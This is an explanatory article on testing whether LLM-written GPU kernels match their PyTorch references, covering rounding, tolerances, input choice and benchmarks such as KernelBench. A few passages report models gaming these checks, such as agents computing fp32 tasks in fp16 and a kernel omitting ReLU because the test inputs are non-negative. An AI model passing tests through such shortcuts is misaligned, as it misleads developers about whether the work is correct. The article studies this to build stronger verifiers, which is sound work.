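# Checking whether LLM-rewritten code computes the same function as a reference: test inputs, numerical tolerances and silent mismatches

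## The reference, the rewrite and floating-point rounding

Checking LLM-rewritten numerical code means deciding whether a faster program, written by a language model, still computes the same function as the trusted program it replaces. The trusted program, called the reference, is usually a short piece of PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks. The rewritten program, called the candidate, is usually a kernel, a function that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where thousands of threads execute it at once, each on its own part of the data. Developers want these rewrites because kernels largely determine how fast a neural network runs and how much it costs to run. To decide whether to trust a rewrite, they rely almost entirely on an automatic test that runs both programs and compares their numerical outputs.

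### One module and its fused kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 PyTorch programs to speed up. One of these programs takes a tensor x (an array of numbers, here with B rows and I columns) and applies four operations in turn. In condensed form:

```
y = x @ W.T                      # multiply by a weight matrix with H rows
y = y / 2
y = y.sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)   # add up each row
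y = y * s                        # scale by a constant
```

PyTorch runs every line as a separate kernel, sometimes as several. The first writes a matrix of B × H numbers to the GPU's large, slow memory, the next reads the matrix back, halves it and writes it out again, and so on down the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, replaced all four lines with a single kernel that works like this:

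```
each thread takes one row b:
    total = 0
    for h in 0 .. H-1:
        dot = 0
        for i in 0 .. I-1:
            dot = dot + x[b,i] * W[h,i]
        total = total + dot / 2
    out[b] = total * s
```

Programmers call this merging of operations fusion. It saves time because the kernel doesn't write intermediate values to slow memory and read them back, and this kernel ran 2.6 times as fast as the PyTorch original. A GPU launches threads in groups called thread blocks, and the threads in a block can share a small scratch memory and wait for one another. The kernel above does neither, since a single thread processes each row. Kernels that split a row among many threads need to do both, and are harder to get right.

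On paper the two programs agree. For each row b, both compute

out_b = s · Σ_h ½ Σ_i x_bi W_hi.

A rewrite could go further and move the sum over h inside, which gives (s/2) · Σ_i x_bi (Σ_h W_hi). The program could then sum each column of W beforehand and skip the matrix multiplication. All three versions compute the same function of real numbers, but on a GPU they will generally return slightly different values. A useful test has to allow for those differences and still reject an incorrect kernel, such as one that sums along the wrong dimension.

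### Equivalence over a domain

A rewrite is functionally equivalent to its reference if it gives the same output, apart from permitted rounding differences, on every input in an agreed domain. The usual check is differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs, often random ones, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain on even one input, the programs are not equivalent. Agreement proves equivalence only if the tests cover every input in the domain.

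Testing every possible input is occasionally feasible. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a GPU can run through them all. But the count grows exponentially as the function takes more numbers. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) compared software models of NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication hardware with the hardware itself. They counted roughly 10⁷⁷ possible inputs for the product of two vectors of sixteen 8-bit numbers each, so they tested random samples and some carefully designed cases instead.

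Ouyang and colleagues give a more general reason for sampling, which is that program equivalence is undecidable. A procedure that settled it for all programs would also settle whether any program halts, which is impossible. A kernel working on tensors of fixed size has finitely many inputs, though, so the practical obstacle is that there are too many to test. They also think random testing suits AI kernels particularly well, since these have simple control flow and mostly do arithmetic. This seems right for many mistakes. A wrong index, for example, will usually spoil the output on almost any random input.

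Random test inputs can miss mistakes that depend on rare values. Vu and Tan (2026), whose system *RACER* compares kernels as algebraic formulas, found one such mistake in the kernel library attorch. Hardshrink sets small inputs to zero and keeps the rest. PyTorch keeps x only if |x| > λ, but the attorch kernel also keeps x when |x| = λ. At the default λ = 0.5, the two disagree on two of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs. A number drawn from the standard normal distribution and rounded to 32 bits hits one of these two about once in 32 million draws. When it does, PyTorch returns 0 and attorch returns 0.5 or −0.5, a difference larger than any sensible test tolerance.

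Developers also usually leave unwritten which inputs a function must accept. The four-line reference above works for any B, H and I and for several number formats. The kernel that replaced it reads only 32-bit numbers, and its index arithmetic is correct only if the rows of x lie one after another in memory. Whether these limits are a defect depends on what callers will pass to the kernel. Such limits are often deliberate, because a kernel tuned to particular sizes can be much faster than a general one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post gives this as the reason the benchmark checks candidates only at prescribed shapes. Human programmers also trade generality for speed. vLLM and SGLang, two systems for serving language models, each ship a kernel for the same normalisation step. Vu and Tan report that one of these kernels accepts any size of input, while the other is tuned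 to the sizes its developers expected.

The correct output is less clear for extreme values, because the reference's own behaviour there may be an accident. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of computing the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰). In 32-bit arithmetic PyTorch returns infinity because the squares overflow, although the true answer, about 1.4142 × 10²⁰, fits the format. A candidate that scales the vector down first would return the true answer and so disagree with the reference. By the definition above, that candidate is wrong on any domain that includes this input, yet most users would prefer it. For inputs that already contain infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0/0), PyTorch doesn't guarantee how its linear-algebra functions behave, and they may even crash. Anyone who wants to test such inputs has to decide first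 what the right answer is.

### Why correct programs differ in the last digits

The simplest test, which requires bitwise identical outputs, could reject even the reference itself if someone moved it to another machine. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results for computations that are mathematically the same, nor across releases, nor between a CPU and a GPU. For example, the first product in a batched matrix multiplication may differ from the same product computed alone.

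The cause is rounding. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, the significand, so nearly every operation has to round its result. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, states the standard model:

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here fl(·) is the computed result, op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounding to the nearest representable number. The model holds as long as the result stays within the format's range. Five formats matter for GPU kernels:

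| Format | Total bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 64 | 52 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

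Every normal number has a leading 1 that the format does not store, which is why u is 2⁻²⁴ for fp32 and not 2⁻²³. (Documentation often lists "epsilon" instead, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number and equals 2u.) The name TF32 is misleading because the format has only 19 bits: one sign bit, eight exponent bits and ten significand bits. It exists only inside the matrix hardware. According to NVIDIA, the numbers are stored in memory as fp32, and the hardware shortens them just before it multiplies.

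Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Near 10⁸, neighbouring fp32 numbers lie 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Hence (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. In other words, floating-point addition is not associative. That example is extreme because the large terms cancel and leave only the part that rounding destroyed. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* works through a more ordinary one, with A = 2 + 2⁻²², B = 1 + 2⁻²³ and C = 8 + 2⁻²⁰, all of them exact in fp32:

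- (A + B) + C gives 11 + 2⁻¹⁹, about 11.0000019.
- A + (B + C) gives 11 + 2⁻²⁰, about 11.0000010.
- The exact sum is about 11.0000013.

The two computed sums are neighbours in fp32, and neither equals the true one.

Changes in summation order are common in fast GPU code. The fused kernel above adds each row's products from left to right in one thread. For matrix multiplication, PyTorch uses a library that splits long sums into pieces, sums the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The split depends on tile sizes, the number of running totals and other choices that the library makes based on the matrix shapes and GPU model, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Some kernels let many threads add to the same memory location in the order they arrive. NVIDIA warns that this order can vary between runs, so the last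 digits of the result may vary too.

Results can also differ because of the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once, whereas separate instructions round twice. In an example from an NVIDIA white paper, a = b = 1 + 2⁻²³ and c = −(1 + 2⁻²²). Separate instructions round the product to 1 + 2⁻²² and return 0. The fused instruction returns 2⁻⁴⁶, which is exact. Both answers conform to IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA's compiler merges multiplications and additions by default, so the innermost line of the fused kernel probably uses the fused instruction, although it is written as an ordinary multiplication and addition.

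Matrix hardware causes larger differences. Rounding an fp32 input to TF32 can change it by up to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ of its value, which is 8,192 times the unit roundoff of fp32. By default, PyTorch turns TF32 on for convolutions and off for matrix multiplications, so the precision of the reference already varies between operations. With TF32 on, even multiplying a matrix by the identity may change it. Matrix units also depart from IEEE 754 in how they add. Khattak and Mikaitis found that, for fp16 inputs, NVIDIA's V100 adds four products at once and the later A100 adds eight, so the same instruction can return different bits on the two chips.

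Guaranteeing correct rounding for exponentials, sines and similar functions takes so much computation that most libraries only specify a bound on the error. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *A more accurate, performance-competitive implementation of expf()*, put the worst error of the standard fp32 exponential in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, at about 2.3 times the gap between neighbouring numbers. CUDA also has what NVIDIA's *Single Precision Intrinsics* calls a "fast approximate" exponential. A candidate rewrite of softmax, or of any other operation that uses exponentials, may legitimately use this version for speed if the agreed accuracy allows it.

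### False acceptance and false rejection

Because correct programs can round differently, the test must allow some difference between their outputs, called the tolerance. A false rejection occurs when a correct candidate fails because its rounding difference exceeds the tolerance. A false acceptance occurs when a candidate that computes a different function passes, either because no sampled input exposed the difference or because the difference was smaller than the tolerance. Widening the tolerance reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

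Sometimes no tolerance separates rounding from error. Vu and Tan describe a bug in FlagGems, another kernel library, in the code for instance normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel of an image by its variance v. The program stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, the kernel should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which equals v + 2ε. With v = 1 and PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁵, the result is 1.00002 instead of 1.

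That error is more than 300 times the unit roundoff of fp32, so a strict enough fp32 test might catch it. But a single rounding to fp16 can change a correct result by 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 24 times as much, so a tolerance wide enough to accept correct fp16 code also accepts the wrong formula. On a nearly constant channel, the same bug causes a large relative error. If v is 10⁻⁵, the kernel returns 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the true variance. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from production libraries, and in six of them the tolerance hid the faulty logic. They argue that a small systematic error of this sort can build up over millions of training steps until training fails.

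Developers are also more likely to notice a good kernel that fails than a bad one that passes. They will look into the failure and may well loosen the tolerance, whereas a pass gives them no reason to look. They may therefore be tempted to set a loose tolerance, and there can be good reasons to do so. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released its benchmark, it chose a tolerance of 10⁻², which it called generous, so that candidates could change precision or use another algorithm. The instance-normalisation error at v = 1 is 500 times smaller than this tolerance.

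## The standard test, step by step

Many later projects copy KernelBench's correctness check. At least one system, the set of cooperating language-model agents described in PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, now passes it on all 250 tasks. How much that result means depends on the check itself, which is a short routine in the benchmark's code.

### What the routine does

Each task is a Python file that defines the reference as a class named Model, along with two functions. get_init_inputs() returns the arguments for building the module, and get_inputs() returns the tensors to run it on. The language model receives the reference and writes a replacement class named ModelNew. In one task from Ouyang and colleagues, the reference multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, and get_inputs() fills both with numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each call draws new numbers, but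 the matrix sizes are constants in the file.

In condensed form, the check works like this:

```
set_seed(s);  reference = Model(*init_inputs)
set_seed(s);  candidate = ModelNew(*init_inputs)

for t in 5 trial seeds derived from s:
    set_seed(t)
    inputs   = get_inputs()
    expected = reference(*inputs)
    actual   = candidate(*inputs)
    if actual.shape != expected.shape:
        reject
    if not allclose(expected, actual, atol=tol, rtol=tol):
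        reject
accept
```

The test also rejects a candidate that raises an exception. *AdaExplore* (2026), which presents a system that searches for faster kernels, describes the same order of steps for its own check. That check derives the trial seeds from one fixed base seed, so a second run draws the same inputs as the first. The routine also builds each module only once, so the five trials vary the inputs but not the weights.

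Ouyang and colleagues chose five trials as a compromise between catching errors and saving time, and tested that choice on 100 generated kernels. Of these, 17 did not compile, 10 crashed, 4 returned the wrong shape, 19 returned wrong values and 50 passed. With 100 trials instead of five, the passing kernels still passed every trial and the 19 with wrong values still failed every one, so the extra trials changed no verdict.

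Some kernels fail on only some draws of the inputs. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 kernels that another project's test had already accepted, and compared the results with those of their reimplementation of the same check. The two agreed on 98.5% of the kernels. Because the two had drawn different inputs, KernelBench's code rejected six kernels that the reimplementation had accepted. The largest errors in those six ranged from 0.14 to 5.10, far too large to be rounding error in most operations.

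### Giving both modules the same weights

The routine above resets the seed before it builds each module because many references contain layers with weights, such as convolutions, which PyTorch initializes with random numbers. If the harness (the program that runs the test) set the seed only once, before building both modules, the reference would get the first numbers in the random sequence and the candidate would get the ones after them. Even two copies of the same code would then have different weights and return unrelated outputs.

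Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, left out that reset in their verification program. Three convolution kernels that were correct to within bf16 rounding then appeared to have errors of 140%. Unrelated weights should produce an error of about this size. They measured error as the size of the difference between the two outputs divided by the size of the reference output. If the outputs are independent and centred on zero, with the same standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, so the relative error is √2, or about 141%.

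A kernel that reads from the wrong place in memory can produce the same figure, so the figure alone doesn't show which program is at fault. To find out, testers can run a known-correct kernel through the whole test as a control and see whether it passes. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors of various kinds during their project, and a control of this sort exposed four of them.

Resetting the seed gives both modules the same weights only if the candidate draws its weights in the same order and with the same shapes as the reference. If a candidate merges two layers into one large weight matrix, or creates some other random tensor first, its weights will differ and the check will reject it even if its arithmetic is right. A language model can avoid this by building the same PyTorch layers in the same order as the reference and replacing only the computation that uses them. A harness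 could instead copy the reference's weights into the candidate, but it would then need a rule for matching the two modules' parameters.

### Shape, number format and device

The routine compares shapes separately because allclose doesn't require them to match. Like most PyTorch operations, allclose broadcasts, stretching a smaller tensor to fit a larger one. If the reference returns 4,096 ones and the candidate returns a single 1, allclose returns True. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the announcement of a revised version of the benchmark, mentions early tasks that applied a softmax after a global mean. Those tasks output only ones, because the softmax of a single number is always 1. The shape comparison rejects the single 1, but not a kernel that fills a tensor of the right shape with ones without reading its input.

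The routine also assumes that a module returns one tensor. Some modules return several, such as an output and a hidden state. A harness for these has to check that both programs return the same number of tensors in the same order, then compare them pair by pair.

The routine doesn't check the number format explicitly, but allclose raises an error when the two tensors have different formats, so a candidate that returns fp16 instead of fp32 still fails. A harness loses this check if it converts both outputs to fp32 before comparing them, which is convenient when the outputs are in half precision. Similarly, PyTorch raises an error when comparing a large tensor on the GPU with one on the CPU, unless the harness has first moved both to the same device.

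A conversion inside the candidate is harder to detect. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from NVIDIA, describes agents that computed an fp32 task in fp16 and converted the result back to fp32. The output then has the right format, so the lost precision shows only in its values. Lin and colleagues tightened their tolerances in response, but they still accept lower internal precision if the result stays within them, since some tasks don't need full fp32 precision.

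### How allclose compares values

For every pair of elements, allclose checks whether

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|,

and a single failing element makes the whole comparison fail. With atol = rtol = 10⁻², a candidate may return anything from 98.99 to 101.01 where the reference returns 100. Where the reference returns 0.005, the candidate may return 0 or even a small negative number. The absolute term decides the matter for small outputs, the relative term for large ones.

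PyTorch multiplies rtol by the second argument of the comparison function. The KernelBench code that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce passes the candidate's output second, so the allowance grows with the candidate's value instead of the reference's. This hardly changes the accepted range at these tolerances. For a reference value of 100, the range becomes 99.00 to 101.02.

Because every element must pass, the check can be stricter than a tolerance of one per cent suggests. In the matrix product with 131,072 terms in each sum, the 65,536 outputs have a standard deviation of about 362, but some 1,400 of them should fall within 10 of zero, where the permitted difference is at most 0.11. A kernel that left out the last term of every sum would change a typical output by about 1. That difference is within the tolerance for an output of 362, but the check would reject the kernel because of the outputs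 near zero.

NaNs and infinities follow separate rules. By default, allclose treats a NaN as different from everything, including another NaN, so a candidate fails even if it returns NaN in exactly the same places as the reference. Setting equal_nan to true makes two NaNs in the same position count as equal. That is the right setting when the test inputs contain NaNs on purpose, but it also means that a broken reference that returns only NaNs will match a candidate that does the same. Infinities must match exactly, including their sign. If PyTorch applied the formula to them, any finite number would pass against an infinite reference, because the allowance would be infinite too.

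Developers who write their own comparison can easily accept a kernel that outputs NaN. A typical version computes the largest absolute difference and rejects the kernel if it exceeds the tolerance. If one element is NaN, the largest difference is also NaN, and the test accepts the kernel because "NaN > tolerance" is false. Lin and colleagues avoid this by checking for unexpected infinities and NaNs before they compare values. They also reject an output of all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too.

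### Training mode and stored state

The routine works only if a module's output depends solely on its inputs and weights, which is not true of some PyTorch modules. Every new module starts in training mode, in which a dropout layer randomly sets some elements to zero and scales up the rest. Two passes through the same module with the same input then give different results, so even the reference would fail against a copy of itself. Turning off gradient recording, which test code commonly does to save memory, does not turn off training mode.

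A harness can make the reference and the candidate drop the same elements by resetting the seed before each forward pass, as long as the candidate calls PyTorch's own dropout. A fused kernel that generates its own random numbers will usually drop different elements and fail the test, even if it drops them with the right probability. The harness can instead switch both modules to evaluation mode, where dropout does nothing. But then a candidate that omits dropout passes, and anyone who trains with it gets a different model. Batch normalisation also depends on the mode. It uses the current batch's mean and variance in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode, so a test in one mode doesn't check the other.

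Stored state can also link trials that should be independent. In the first version of KernelBench, some recurrent networks kept their hidden state between calls, so the output of the second trial depended on the inputs of the first. A candidate that started each call from the same initial state would agree with the reference in the first trial and fail in the second. In v0.1, these networks take the hidden state as an input and return it.

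### What changed after the 2025 paper

The repair to the recurrent networks followed an outside review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, modified KernelBench to build the test set for its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence, METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks. Some had outputs smaller than the tolerance of 10⁻², some had outputs that barely changed with the random seed, and others simplified algebraically to a constant, as mean(softmax(x)) does. On such tasks, a program that ignores its input can pass all five trials. The Stanford group repaired most of the tasks and replaced a few, but kept some aggressive reductions because real models use them.

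Version 0.1 also made many tensors larger, so that each task in the first two levels takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. This was meant to improve timing measurements, but it also affects correctness testing. The elements in each row of a softmax output add up to 1, so they are smaller on average when the row is longer. Agarwal and colleagues tested a softmax task with 393,216 elements per row, where the average output is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. An output of all zeros passes this task under every tolerance that KernelBench has used.

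Stanford Scaling Intelligence also added a function, rand_mix, that draws inputs from several distributions, including uniform, exponential and log-normal. Users have to switch it on, because the tasks still use the normal distribution by default.

The tolerance now depends on the number format. The code that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce sets both atol and rtol to 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and leaves them at 10⁻² for fp16 and bf16. The number of trials is still five. The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own port of Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark. By default, the port runs five trials in fp32 and requires all of them to pass. It also scans the candidate's source code for forbidden shortcuts before running it.

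Shah and Shrestha measured the effect of the stricter fp32 setting by applying both versions of the check to 2,638 machine-written kernels. The 2025 settings accepted 93.7% and the newer ones 84.6%, a difference of about 240 kernels. Some of the additional rejections may be correct kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% on the single-operation tasks at a tolerance of 10⁻³ and 83.0% at 10⁻⁴. It attributes the lower score to the default tolerance being too strict for kernels that add numbers in a different order from PyTorch.

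The matrix product with 131,072 terms supports this. Ouyang and colleagues print a model-written kernel for it in which each thread adds its products one after another. By a rough estimate, the accumulated rounding error is about 10⁻³. That is well within the old tolerance, but for outputs near zero it is several times the new one, so a correct kernel would probably fail. For convolutions, the error may even come from the reference. By default, PyTorch rounds their inputs to TF32, which can change each input by nearly five times the new relative tolerance, so a candidate that computes in full fp32 could fail because it is more accurate than the reference.

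### Settings in other suites

Several other suites use a similar comparison with different settings. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) examines KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK. The last two test kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code. The three suites differ in how many inputs they try, but each fixes one shape, one data type and one tolerance per kernel. *KernelBenchX* (2026) varies the input values more, and SOL-ExecBench varies the shapes.

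| Suite | Test inputs | Shapes and data types | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, 2025 paper | 5 random draws | one shape per task; fp32 | atol = rtol = 10⁻² |
| KernelBench, current code | 5 random draws | one shape per task; fp32, with fp16 and bf16 as options | 10⁻⁴ in fp32, 10⁻² in fp16 and bf16 |
| TritonBench and GEAK | number differs between the two | one shape and one data type per kernel | fixed for each kernel |
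| KernelBenchX | normal draws, then draws with outliers | several data types | set by data type; three other measures for quantised tasks |
| SOL-ExecBench | several seeded draws | about 16 shapes per problem; mostly bf16 and fp32, some 8-bit and 4-bit formats | calibrated for each shape |

In KernelBenchX's outlier mode, each input element has a 0.1% chance of being multiplied by 50. For quantised tasks, which use numbers stored in very few bits, the suite replaces allclose with cosine similarity, relative error and root-mean-square error, and a kernel must pass all three. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two outputs, so a kernel whose results were all double the correct values would still score a perfect 1. The two error measures are meant to catch such scaling errors.

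SOL-ExecBench sets its tolerances for bf16 and fp32 by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measuring the absolute tolerance it needs and adding a 25% margin. Each tolerance also specifies what share of the elements must match, so a kernel can pass even if a few elements don't. The suite includes 26 problems from FlashInfer-Bench, which recorded operations and their shapes in running language-model servers. Each of these problems has between 7 and 48 test cases. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a total of 3,957 cases for SOL-ExecBench, and the benchmark's website checks a submitted kernel on all of them, which makes it much harder for a kernel that works at only one size to pass.

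Two other suites also depart from the standard routine. BackendBench runs candidates through the tests that PyTorch's developers wrote for their own operators, with tensor shapes taken from real models. robust-kbench tests kernels under a wider range of conditions and has language models judge whether they are correct. Shah and Shrestha object that such a judge's own error rate must be measured before its judgments can count as evidence.

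Even projects that use plain allclose set different tolerances. *AdaExplore* sets both tolerances to 10⁻², while *KernelBand* (2025), another system for optimising kernels, sets both to 10⁻⁴. Their correctness rates are therefore not directly comparable.

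## Choosing the values in the test inputs

A test can catch a faulty kernel only if its inputs make the kernel's output differ from the reference's. Most suites draw their inputs at random, and the distribution they draw from matters more than the number of draws.

### What five random draws establish

If a fraction p of all possible draws would expose a bug, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With KernelBench's five trials, a bug that shows on one draw in ten goes undetected 59% of the time. Five passes give 95% confidence only that p is below about 45%, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. A hundred passes lower that limit to 3%, and about 3,000 lower it to 0.1%.

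Five trials usually detect bugs more reliably than these figures suggest, because each draw fills whole tensors. If a bug corrupts each output element independently with probability q, a draw with N output elements exposes it with probability p = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. A bug that corrupts one element in a million will almost certainly show up in a tensor of ten million elements. So p tends to be close to either 1 or 0, which would explain why Ouyang and colleagues saw no verdict change when they went from five trials to 100.

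When p is close to 0, more draws from the same generator hardly help. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 CUDA kernels from three public collections of model-written code. Five draws from each task's own generator rejected 177 kernels, and 32 draws rejected 179. Using eight different value distributions for the 32 runs instead rejected 289. Testing with boundary values, such as zeros and extreme magnitudes, rejected 309.

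Of the 548 kernels that passed all five draws, 136 failed in fp32 on other input values. Some of these failures are debatable, because Li and colleagues assumed that a kernel must handle every finite number, which its developers may never have promised. One kernel adds 10⁻¹² before taking an inverse square root but the reference doesn't, so they return infinities in different places when the inputs are extremely small. Another exceeds the tolerance in 403 of 277 million output elements, by so little that ordinary rounding may be the cause.

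### Inputs with only one sign

Stanford Scaling Intelligence describes the normal distribution as KernelBench's default, but many of the current task files call torch.rand, which draws uniformly from [0, 1). *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reseeding cannot expose certain bugs with such inputs. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a kernel that omits ReLU on these inputs gives the right answer on every draw. At least one model has written a kernel that exploits this.

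Test inputs below 1 can also hide an overflow bug in softmax. Careful implementations prevent overflow by subtracting the largest input before exponentiating. When every input is below 1, no exponential exceeds 2.72, so a kernel without the subtraction passes too.

Inputs of both signs can also reveal when a kernel changes its own input. One of the 136 kernels applies ReLU in place, so it overwrites the negative entries of its input tensor. Its output is correct, but any later operation that reads the same input gets the wrong numbers. Li and colleagues noticed because they compare the input tensors after the call as well as the outputs. The kernel had changed 805 million of the 1.6 billion elements in an input tensor with both signs, but it changes nothing when the inputs are all non-negative.

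The optional rand_mix function in KernelBench v0.1 only partly solves this. Its normal, uniform and Laplace distributions are symmetric around zero, but its exponential and log-normal distributions produce only positive numbers.

### Values that a generator rarely hits

The hardshrink kernel from attorch differs from PyTorch only where an input equals λ or −λ exactly, and λ is 0.5 by default. Generators of uniform fp32 numbers commonly pick one of the 2²⁴ multiples of 2⁻²⁴ in [0, 1), all equally likely, so each element equals 0.5 with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 16.8 million.

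Whether a test finds the bug then depends on the size of the tensor. Five draws of a 10,000-element tensor have a 0.3% chance of containing 0.5 at least once. KernelBench's ReLU task uses a tensor of 4,096 × 393,216 elements, and a hardshrink test of that size would contain 0.5 about 96 times per draw. A tester who knows the threshold can instead write 0.5 and −0.5 into a small tensor.

A larger test input doesn't help if the generator never produces the value that exposes the bug. For example, loss functions often reserve a special label for elements they should ignore, and a generator that draws labels only from the valid classes never produces it. Vu and Tan classify seven of their 82 bugs as needing values that the usual generators rarely or never produce, and some of these seven involve such labels.

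### Errors that later operations hide

An input can trigger a bug yet barely change the output, because later operations shrink the error. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) work through an example in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*. Their tool, Dirigo, which compares programs symbolically at single output positions, found 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed ordinary tests.

The example comes from task 36 in KernelBench's second level. The reference applies a transposed convolution with 16 output channels, takes the minimum over the channels, sums the 64 values in each column, applies GELU and adds a bias. GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) is a smooth variant of ReLU, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It returns almost x for large positive x and almost 0 for very negative x.

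The candidate computes the minimum and the sum in one kernel. Each block of 256 threads writes partial sums to shared memory, then combines them in a loop that halves their number at every step. The loop should stop when 32 are left, which a single warp (a group of 32 threads that can exchange values directly) then adds up. Instead, it stops one step early, with 64 left, and the warp reads only 32 of them, so the kernel adds up only half of each column.

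This is a large error, but GELU removes it. On KernelBench's default inputs, the convolution returns roughly normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.13. The smallest of 16 such values is nearly always negative, mostly between −0.4 and −0.1. Half a column then sums to between −10 and −4, and a whole column to about twice that. GELU(−4) is about −0.0001 and GELU(−8) is practically zero, so both programs return little more than the bias.

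The kernel would fail the test at a tolerance of 10⁻² only if the half-column sum rose above about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output positions, and the sum never rose above −3.7. The two programs differed by at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. KernelBench's newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ might catch the kernel on some draws, but the reported difference would be small enough to mistake for rounding.

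### Errors that cancel in an average

Averaging can also hide an error. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a hinge loss kernel written by Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. The inputs are an N × N matrix of predictions p, with N = 32,768, and a vector of N targets t, each +1 or −1. The reference returns the mean of max(0, 1 − p_ij t_j), which uses one target per column, but the kernel multiplies by t_i instead, which uses one target per row.

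With predictions between 0 and 1, the term 1 − p·t is never negative, so the maximum has no effect. The kernel's result then differs from the reference's by

D = (1/N²) Σ_ij p_ij (t_j − t_i).

Write p_ij = ½ + e_ij, where e_ij has mean 0 and variance 1/12. The constant ½ contributes nothing, because t_j − t_i adds up to zero over all pairs. That leaves the e_ij, which are independent of one another and of the targets. The factor t_j − t_i is 0 for about half of the pairs and ±2 for the others, so its mean square is 2. Hence

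Var(D) = (1/N⁴) · N² · 2/12 = 1/(6N²),

and the standard deviation of D is 1/(√6 · N), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The correct result is close to 1, so allclose with both tolerances at 10⁻³ permits a difference of 2 × 10⁻³, about 160 times the typical error. With both at 10⁻⁴, it still permits about 16 times the typical error. The predictions hardly affect the output, so a kernel that never read them and returned 1 − ½ · mean(t) would typically be off by only 9 × 10⁻⁶. The error shrinks as 1/N, so it is even harder to detect with larger tensors.

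Predictions that depend on the targets expose the bug. If p_ij is 1 in the columns where t_j = 1 and 0 elsewhere, and there are as many positive targets as negative ones, the reference returns ½ and the kernel returns 1.

### Scaled and negated inputs

*KernelBench-Verified*, Meta researchers' stricter version of the benchmark, runs every kernel on four versions of the task's inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and negated. The larger values should expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, and the smaller ones should expose underflow and divisions by a tiny variance. The negated values should expose code that works only for positive numbers.

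The suite rescales only floating-point tensors and leaves zeros unchanged, which keeps triangular and sparse matrices intact. It keeps shapes fixed so that kernels tuned to one shape can still pass. A kernel must pass on all four versions of the input, at a tolerance of 10⁻³ in fp32. The suite drops any version on which the reference returns an infinity or NaN or raises an error, which happened for two of the 1,000 combinations of problem and input.

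*KernelBench-Verified* applied the suite to kernels from seven models. For 29 of the 250 problems (11.6%), at least one model had a kernel that passed on the standard inputs and failed in the new suite. Another six problems (2.4%) also had such a kernel, and some model's measured speedup on them fell by at least half when PyTorch could use TF32 in the timing comparison. The share of kernels that were faulty may be quite different from these shares of problems, because one faulty kernel from any of the seven models is enough to count a problem. Each model had five attempts per problem, so it could still solve a problem after one of its kernels had failed.

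Of these 35 problems, 26 are single operations, seven are chains of operations and two are whole models. Shortcuts are easiest to write for single operations such as activations and losses. Masking may also contribute, since an error in a longer chain has more chances to disappear before it reaches the output.

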